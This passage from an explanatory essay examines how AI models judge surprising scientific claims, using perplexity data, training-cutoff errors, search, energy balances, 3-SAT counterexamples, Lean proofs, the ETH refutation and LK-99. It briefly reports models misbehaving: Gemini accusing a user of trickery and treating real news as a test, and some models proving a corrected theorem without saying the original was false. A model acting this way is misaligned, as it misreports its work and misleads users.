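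People also find it hard to judge which of two papers is better. Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers of the same conference submissions agree on this only 61 per cent of the time. Training also helps models judge research. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel biology hypothesis 69 per cent of the time.

The scientists' ratings are an imperfect standard, since nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists thought ideas similar to their own were more likely to be true, and their willingness to adopt an idea depended much more on its probability than on its novelty. A model that agreed with them perfectly would reproduce those preferences.

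There is better evidence that people are hostile to novelty than that AI models are. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned medical research proposals to expert evaluators, who gave lower scores to highly novel ones. Model reviewers may even overrate work that uses the word "novel". For *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), Thelwall had an open OpenAI model score 73,489 life sciences articles. The word appeared in the title or abstract of 12.0 per cent of the higher-scoring half and 6.1 per cent of the lower-scoring half. The articles that used it could have been better, but authors can add the word to any abstract.

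A model that is poor at telling strong papers from weak ones still harms good unconventional work. If it gives almost every paper about 6 out of 10, small things such as a confident tone or a famous university can decide which papers pass. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that this weakness is enough to reward low-effort work that suits the evaluator, even if the evaluator has no preference for AI authors. Li and colleagues also found some human-written papers that their model reviewers kept scoring low through repeated rounds of revision. Human reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

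Every model that Bao and colleagues tested was less likely than the scientists to hypothesize that an effect does not exist. This matters for unconventional claims because some important discoveries take that form, such as the finding that a standard treatment does nothing. Journals publish few such results, so models have few examples to learn from.

### What a model's surprise is worth

Language models also react to a text in a way that requires no verdict. As a model reads, it assigns a probability to each next word, or more exactly to each token, which is a word or part of one. Perplexity summarises how improbable the whole text was:

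perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) measured the perplexity of more than two million abstracts. They used five open models and tested each only on papers published after its training data ended, so that it could not have memorised them. The averages below are for Llama-3-8B.

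| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| Papers a panel of scientists called surprising | 13.20 |
| Papers behind *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |

Papers that models find improbable are thus more likely to become celebrated, and papers that won conference awards also had higher perplexity than the rest. But retracted papers are about as improbable as the celebrated ones. In the natural and social sciences, improbable papers were over-represented both in the journals with the highest impact factors and in those with the lowest. Human reviewers were also less certain about them and disagreed more. (In the arts and humanities the pattern was reversed, with the most predictable papers appearing in the most prestigious journals.)

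A model that rejected papers because they surprised it would discard many of the best papers along with the worst. Suppose that 1 per cent of ordinary papers turn out to be breakthroughs and 1 per cent turn out to be badly wrong, and that both figures are 2 per cent for surprising papers. Surprising papers are still as likely to be breakthroughs as to be badly wrong, but they are twice as likely as ordinary papers to be one or the other, which is a good reason to check them more carefully.

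This applies to papers published in journals. Among manuscripts that strangers send to a chatbot, breakthroughs are much rarer and mistakes more common, so a surprising manuscript is still probably wrong. Perplexity also measures the text rather than the claim. Replacing words with synonyms changed it only slightly, so it reflects more than vocabulary. But a paper on the perpetual motion generator, written in the usual phrases about magnets and coils, might not have a high perplexity even though its conclusion contradicts physics. The conclusion is improbable because of the evidence for conservation of energy, which the model has to weigh separately.

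### Answering a sceptical user

Models can also become more orthodox in response to the user. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open models about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and varied how sceptical the user sounded. The expected fault was sycophancy, where a model softens its answer and presents a settled question as a debate.

In single answers about climate, Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when answering a strongly sceptical user as when answering a neutral one. A separate judge found the answer to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs. With sceptics, Qwen2.5-7B became somewhat more assertive but softened its tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Users who sounded worried had almost no effect on any of the three models.

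The scientific consensus on all three subjects is well supported, so asserting it is correct. But a user's doubt is not evidence about the climate, so it is no reason for greater confidence. Explaining the evidence in more detail would be a sensible response to doubt, and some of the added phrases may have come with such explanations. It would have been reflexive orthodoxy if the model had only repeated the consensus more firmly after a user supplied a good new measurement, but Cheon did not test this.

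The pattern also did not hold consistently. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly less assertive when the user was sceptical. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate, its statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths became firmer, although this part of the study used few questions. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the results may not apply to the chatbots most people use.

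### Results newer than the model's training

A model can also reject a true claim because the discovery came after its training cutoff. For example, Aaronson reported on 20 November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic's models, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A model trained before then has no record of it.

The model wrongly treats the lack of a record as evidence against a claim. If a user reports that a proof appeared last week, the model will have no record of it whether the report is true or false, so this has a likelihood ratio of 1. A missing record matters only for older claims. If a user says that someone proved the Riemann hypothesis in 1990, a model trained on decades of later mathematics has good reason to reject the claim.

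*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can tell real citations from invented ones, found that they flag many more real papers as suspicious when the papers are newer than their training data. A later training cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, still flagged 41.3 per cent of the real papers from 2024 and 2025 that predated its cutoff. This may be because little other text had mentioned such recent papers by then.

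AI models also reject true claims about recent news. In January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours after it happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Its training data ended in September 2024, but CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the cutoff was not the real problem. When journalism researchers at Columbia University asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Searching takes time and money, so chatbots do it only when an automated system judges that a question needs it. A model that is confident a theorem is unproved may therefore not search for a proof.

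### What searching first can repair

Searching before answering works well as a remedy when someone has already published the result. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's model without an internet connection. The model rejected the date and accused Karpathy of trickery. Once connected, it accepted the date and apologised. Similarly, if a user mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a model should look for the announcement and the Lean code before correcting them.

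A model that searches for evidence can still reject accurate results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user's account of Gemini 3 Pro, quotes the model's reasoning about ordinary news from that year. The model mistook genuine search results for satire, simulation or a test of how it handles imaginary futures. It still nearly always gave a reasonable answer, so the harm was mostly wasted effort. The harm could be greater when only one or two pages report a claim, because the model would have less evidence to overcome its suspicion.

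Access to search doesn't guarantee careful checking either. *GhostCite* (2026) gave 13 models with online search 100 citations to check, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only ERNIE did better than guessing. It caught all 50 invalid citations but also rejected 88 per cent of the valid ones.

Some new results are also hard to find. *HALLMARK* reports that several large databases of research papers take weeks or months to add new preprints. Until then, an empty search is weak evidence against a claim, and the model should say that it could not confirm the claim instead of calling it false. A model can also make the opposite mistake and accept a claim too easily. A search for the generator may lead to the inventor's own website and a few news stories that repeat it, so the model still has to judge whether the announcement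 is credible.

Searching for one result also leaves the model's general expectations out of date. The model can learn that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and still judge the next proof by the standards of 2024, when such a claim from an AI company would have been astonishing. So a model asked about a surprising proof should also look up what similar systems have done recently.

Searching helps least with unpublished work, such as the forty-page proof and yesterday's CXCL10 reading. A search about CXCL10 would mostly return copies of the textbook account, which add no new reason to doubt the reading. The model would do better to look for studies that used the same cells, dose and time point. If it finds none, it can tell the biologist so and say that the reading needs to be repeated.

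## What direct checking can settle

A second measurement would tell the biologist more about CXCL10 than any search of the literature. Checking the work is much better than judging it from outside, and for some claims a model needs no other criterion. Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime number in the seventeenth century, and in 1903 Frank Nelson Cole announced that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without knowing who Cole was or what other mathematicians believed.

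Most claims are harder to check, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes. The times below are rough guesses for a person working with a model.

| Check | Cost | A claim that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Units and orders of magnitude | Minutes | Magnets power a 50-watt lamp for a day |
| Known limiting cases | Minutes | A theory of gravity that gets the Moon's orbit wrong |
| Conservation laws | Minutes on paper, an afternoon with instruments | A generator that puts out more energy than it takes in |
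| A small counterexample | Minutes to hours | A rule for 3-SAT that fails on nine clauses |
| Running the code | Hours | A program that gives wrong answers on small inputs |
| Known barriers | Hours, with specialist knowledge | A proof about P and NP by a method that cannot work |
| A formal proof | Days to months | A manuscript with a gap on page 31 |
| A new experiment | Days to decades | A superconductor that owes its results to an impurity |

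Quick checks are most informative when a claim fails them. If a set of checks catches 60 per cent of false claims and never rejects a true one, any claim that fails is false. Passing only multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/0.4, or 2.5, which raises a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 4,000.

A new theory of gravity has to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's works. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon's acceleration should be 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second squared, which matches the value calculated from its orbit. If a user's theory makes gravity weaken in proportion to the distance instead, it gives 0.16, sixty times too much. A model can point out this error without judging the theory's other claims, such as extra dimensions.

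### An energy balance

The inventor's generator takes in 100 watts and, according to the inventor's meter, puts out 120. It is also warm, so it must be losing heat. A casing of 0.3 square metres that is 10 degrees warmer than the room loses roughly 30 watts. The balance is

power in + power from storage + power created = power out + heat lost

If the machine takes in 100 watts and puts out 150, the other 50 must come from another source. Inventors often credit the magnets, but a kilogram of the strongest permanent magnets stores on the order of 50 joules, enough to supply 50 watts for about one second. If the energy came from heat in the machine's own metal, five kilograms of steel would cool by about 70 degrees an hour, yet the machine is warm. A large hidden battery could supply 50 watts for about a day, but an incorrect meter reading is by far the most likely explanation.

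An inventor who doesn't trust this arithmetic can test the machine without an output meter. They seal the machine and the lamps it powers in a watertight box, put the box in an insulated tank with 20 litres of water, and run the machine for an hour. All the power ends up as heat in the water. If the machine creates no energy, the water warms by 4.3 degrees. If it creates 50 watts, the water warms by 6.5 degrees, and a kitchen thermometer can show the difference. The inventor still needs a reliable meter for the input. A battery could also supply the extra heat for an hour, so running the machine unplugged for a week remains the stronger test.

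### A fast algorithm for a hard problem

Another user claims to solve 3-SAT in *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of variables. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which names three variables and requires at least one of them to have a particular value. With 100 variables, a formula can contain more than a million different clauses. Changing one clause can change the answer, so a correct algorithm has to read them all, which it cannot do in *n*² = 10,000 steps.

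The user might reply that *n*² was a slip and that the method takes *n*⁴ steps. The method gives each variable whichever value satisfies more clauses, and a small counterexample shows that this fails. Take the four clauses "not *x* or *a* or *b*", "not *x* or *a* or not *b*", "not *x* or not *a* or *b*" and "not *x* or not *a* or not *b*". If *x* is true, every choice of *a* and *b* breaks one of them, so *x* has to be false. Five more clauses are each satisfied if *x* is true or if another variable is true, and those other variables can all be true. The method counts five clauses against four, makes *x* true and breaks one of the first four clauses, even though the formula has a solution.

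If a more sophisticated method passes this test, the program is worth running. Twenty variables have 1,048,576 possible combinations of values, so a laptop can find the right answer by trying them all. The model can generate 10,000 random formulas of this size and compare the program's answers with the right ones. The formulas should have about 4.3 clauses per variable, because random formulas with many more or many fewer are usually easy. If the program is wrong on one formula in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors is about 1 in 22,000.

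Speed is harder to test than correctness. Existing programs solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables because those formulas happen to be easy. A new program could be fast on every formula anyone tries and still take exponential time on others.

Running a program can also make a true claim look false. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that its 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough to show the improvement. Anyone who judged the algorithm by timing it would have concluded that it was no better than exhaustive search.

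### Known barriers

A barrier is a theorem showing that a certain method of proof cannot settle a question. The oldest barrier for P versus NP is relativization, which Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay discovered in 1975. They imagined giving every computer the same oracle, a device that answers one kind of question in a single step. They described one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which P differs from NP.

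Many arguments in computer science involve running one program inside another and comparing the outputs, without using any details of how the programs work. Such an argument is just as valid when every program can consult an oracle. With some oracles, P equals NP, so no argument of this kind can prove that P differs from NP.

To test the user's forty-page manuscript against the barrier, a model can add an oracle to every program in the argument and recheck each step. If every step still holds, the proof is wrong, even if nobody has found the gap. If a step fails because it depends on the structure of 3-SAT formulas, the barrier doesn't apply, but the proof may still be wrong.

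A claimed theorem can also conflict with a known result. The journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper claiming that SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, requires close to exhaustive search, which would prove that P differs from NP. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) objects that the paper makes an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. In a note added to a post on Computational Complexity (2025), Allender also pointed out that an algorithm by Williams already runs faster than the paper says is possible. The paper had passed peer review, so a judge who relied on publication would have accepted it.

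### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The author's reputation and the quality of the prose make no difference. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms.

Someone still has to check that the formal theorem matches the author's claim. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Lean's documentation treats this as a separate question from whether the proof is valid. Formal notation can differ from ordinary usage. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, and so does 5 ÷ 0. Any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is provable, because no such numbers exist. If an author mistakenly defines P as the problems a computer can solve in exactly *n* steps,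 it will be easy to prove that P differs from NP, but the proof won't settle the real P versus NP question.

An author can also add axioms. With an added axiom that no fast algorithm for 3-SAT exists, the proof that P differs from NP takes a few lines and is worthless. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics needs only three standard ones, so an extra one is easy to spot.

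In Lean, an author working on a long project can leave a step unproved for the time being by writing "sorry" in its place. Lean displays a warning until someone fills the gap, and it also includes the unproved step in the list of axioms the proof relies on. In a formal version of the user's manuscript, the step on page 31 would be a "sorry" that the user could not replace with a proof.

Reading a theorem's statement is much less work than reading its proof. The model that found the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also wrote the Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the release names the formal version of each main result and the axioms it uses, so a person checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

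A model helping an amateur should write the formal statement first, explain it in plain words and ask someone who knows the subject to confirm it. Any later change to the statement would then be easy to notice. This matters because some models Petrov and colleagues tested proved a corrected theorem without telling the user that the original was false.

Lean cannot check whether axioms about the physical world are true. The inventor could formally derive free energy from an incorrect law of magnetism, and the kernel would accept every step.

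### The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis

One result that depended on the exponential time hypothesis was about finding *k* people in a network of *n* who all know one another. The obvious method checks every group of *k*, which takes roughly *n*ᵏ steps. If the hypothesis were true, no method could do much better for large *k*.

Most of the usual criteria would have counted against OpenAI's refutation of a foundational hypothesis in computer science. It contradicted what many specialists believed, and nobody could demonstrate it by running a program. It was also poorly presented. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo, who had helped propose the hypothesis, called the first version he received from OpenAI "completely unreadable".

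The hypothesis put the minimum running time for 3-SAT at 2 to the power *cn*, with *c* fixed. Apart from factors that matter much less, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power

constant × *n* × (log log *n*) ÷ √(log *n*)

The number multiplying *n* shrinks as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant factor, it is 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and 0.02 when *n* is 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. However small *c* is, this number eventually falls below it, so the hypothesis is false. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, with log log *n* squared, but its multiplier also shrinks to zero, so the proof refutes the hypothesis too.

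Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that both companies announced their results on 26 October.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into understanding. Ryan Williams led this work for the 3-SAT result and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements, and that the team produced a more readable version before the release. The team also planned a fully human-readable proof and a review meeting before the end of the year.

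On 27 October, Szeider published a note confirming that the Lean theorem correctly states the intended result, with the weaker bound. By the next day, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof, aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible bound. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that day that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages a month later. They had used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and possible constructions, but say the main ideas were their own.

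Fortnow had good reason to be confident after only two days. Lean had verified the reasoning, so the main remaining risk was that the formal theorem meant something different from the claimed result. A mistake in OpenAI's definitions would not explain why Anthropic had also found a faster algorithm, or why specialists could write simpler proofs for human readers. These checks tested what Lean could not, though they were not fully independent because the specialists had seen the companies' papers.

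People can still draw false conclusions from a correct proof. Fortnow points out that the results researchers derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. For example, there may still be no good shortcut for finding the *k* people who all know one another. The new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. A user would therefore be wrong to cite the refutation as proof that delivery companies can now plan perfect routes.

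### LK-99

A proof checker could not have settled the claim that LK-99 is a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without any resistance. On 22 July 2023, a South Korean group led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim posted two papers claiming that this compound of lead, phosphorus and oxygen, with some copper added, superconducts at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127 °C. All known superconductors need deep cooling, enormous pressure or both. The evidence included a sudden fall in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

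The recipe required only common chemicals and a furnace, so laboratories around the world began testing it within days. Their first results conflicted. Several groups found no sign of superconductivity, while others filmed samples that partly floated. A group in Nanjing reported zero resistance, but only below −163 °C.

*LK-99 isn't a superconductor* (2023), by Dan Garisto in *Nature*, recounts how researchers explained LK-99's apparent superconductivity. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised the temperature at which the resistance fell, 104.8 °C, as the one at which copper sulfide changes structure. The published recipe produces 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulfur for every part of LK-99, so the samples probably contained copper sulfide. A group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found a similar sudden fall in resistance in a sample with a lot of copper sulfide. Researchers in Beijing showed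 that ordinary magnetism could explain the floating. A group at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they hardly conducted electricity.

Garisto's article appeared on 16 August, 25 days after the claim. The failed replications alone would have left room for doubt, since a laboratory that finds nothing may have made the material badly. The copper sulfide was more convincing because it explained the Korean group's results, just as the loose cable explained why OPERA's neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

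Quick checks could have raised the right suspicion on the first day. A chemist can work out in minutes what the recipe leaves behind. The resistivity at 104.8 °C fell only about tenfold, and was still more than a thousand times that of copper, whereas a superconductor has zero resistance.

### Whether models look for evidence against their own ideas

A check is useful only if the claim could fail it, and people are bad at choosing such checks. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects that the numbers must go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, because it breaks the suspected rule and still fits the real one. Only six people got the rule right the first time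 they announced one.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a similar game in 11 set-ups, some with reasoning switched on. Each starting set of numbers fitted at least four plausible rules. In each of up to 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess at the hidden rule, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted. The models played 80 games in each set-up.

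In every set-up, the model proposed more numbers that fitted its current guess than numbers that contradicted it. The researchers then told the model to pick a property of its last proposal and try numbers with the opposite property, a remedy other psychologists had developed for people. For example, after three increasing numbers it might try three decreasing ones. The table shows the results with reasoning switched on.

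| Model | Tests that contradicted its own guess | Games solved | Games solved with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 34% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12% | 41% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 24% | 35% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 26% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 73% | 78% |

On average, the remedy of thinking in opposites raised the share of games solved from 42 to 55 per cent. Asking for two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't, raised it to 57 per cent. Without reasoning, the models solved 19 per cent of games. Thinking in opposites raised that to 25 per cent, but asking for two rules lowered it to 13 per cent.

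Other things mattered besides looking for contrary evidence. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 41 per cent of its games instead of 33, even though the share of tests that contradicted its guess fell from 33 to 12 per cent. A test that fits the current guess can also be useful. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "numbers that go up by two", 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but breaks the rule, so trying it reveals the mistake. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad hidden rules, for which such tests help less.

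They also trained models on records of games played with the remedy, so that the models would not need special instructions. This also helped the smallest model with mathematics. When told that its answers to competition problems were wrong and given up to five more tries, it solved 60 per cent of one set, compared with 33 per cent before training. The larger model's improvement, from 73 to 80 per cent, could have been due to chance. Someone with a new theory seldom has anyone who can tell them which answers are wrong.

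The models in this study are older than the best models of late 2026, and a number game is much simpler than research. But the remedy takes only one sentence and is easy to apply to the generator. Measuring the output again with the same meter is like trying 8, 10, 12 in the number game, whereas unplugging the machine could show that the inventor's guess is wrong.

### Claims that are hard to check

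Some tests cost more than anyone will pay to check a single claim. Several theories of particle physics predict that protons, which are in every atom, eventually decay. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has monitored tens of thousands of tonnes of water since 1996 without confirming a decay. This rules out the simplest of these theories, but others predict longer proton lifetimes, and testing them would require an even larger detector. Physicists cannot build one for every theory outsiders send them, so they need other criteria for choosing which theories to test. An AI model without a laboratory faces this problem more often, as the agents in *PseudoBench* did with physics claims.

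Vague claims cannot be checked. According to Allan Brooks's theory, numbers change over time, but no calculation can test that until someone specifies which numbers change, by how much, and what anyone would observe. A model can ask the user for those details. If it supplies them itself, it is testing its own theory, and the user can reject a bad result by saying they meant something else. If the user cannot supply them, the model should say that there is nothing definite to check yet.

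Contested data are hard to judge because checking a calculation does not show where the numbers came from. Simple arithmetic can expose some invented or miscopied figures. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2016 as the GRIM test. But carefully fabricated data can pass it, and so can real data with the labels accidentally swapped.

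If two laboratories report opposite changes in CXCL10 and each blames the other's cells, an AI can help by asking for the raw readings and comparing the protocols. The laboratories could then exchange coded samples, so that neither knows which cells received the viral RNA until both have measured them. If one laboratory refuses, the AI has only a report to rely on, which limits how sure it can be.
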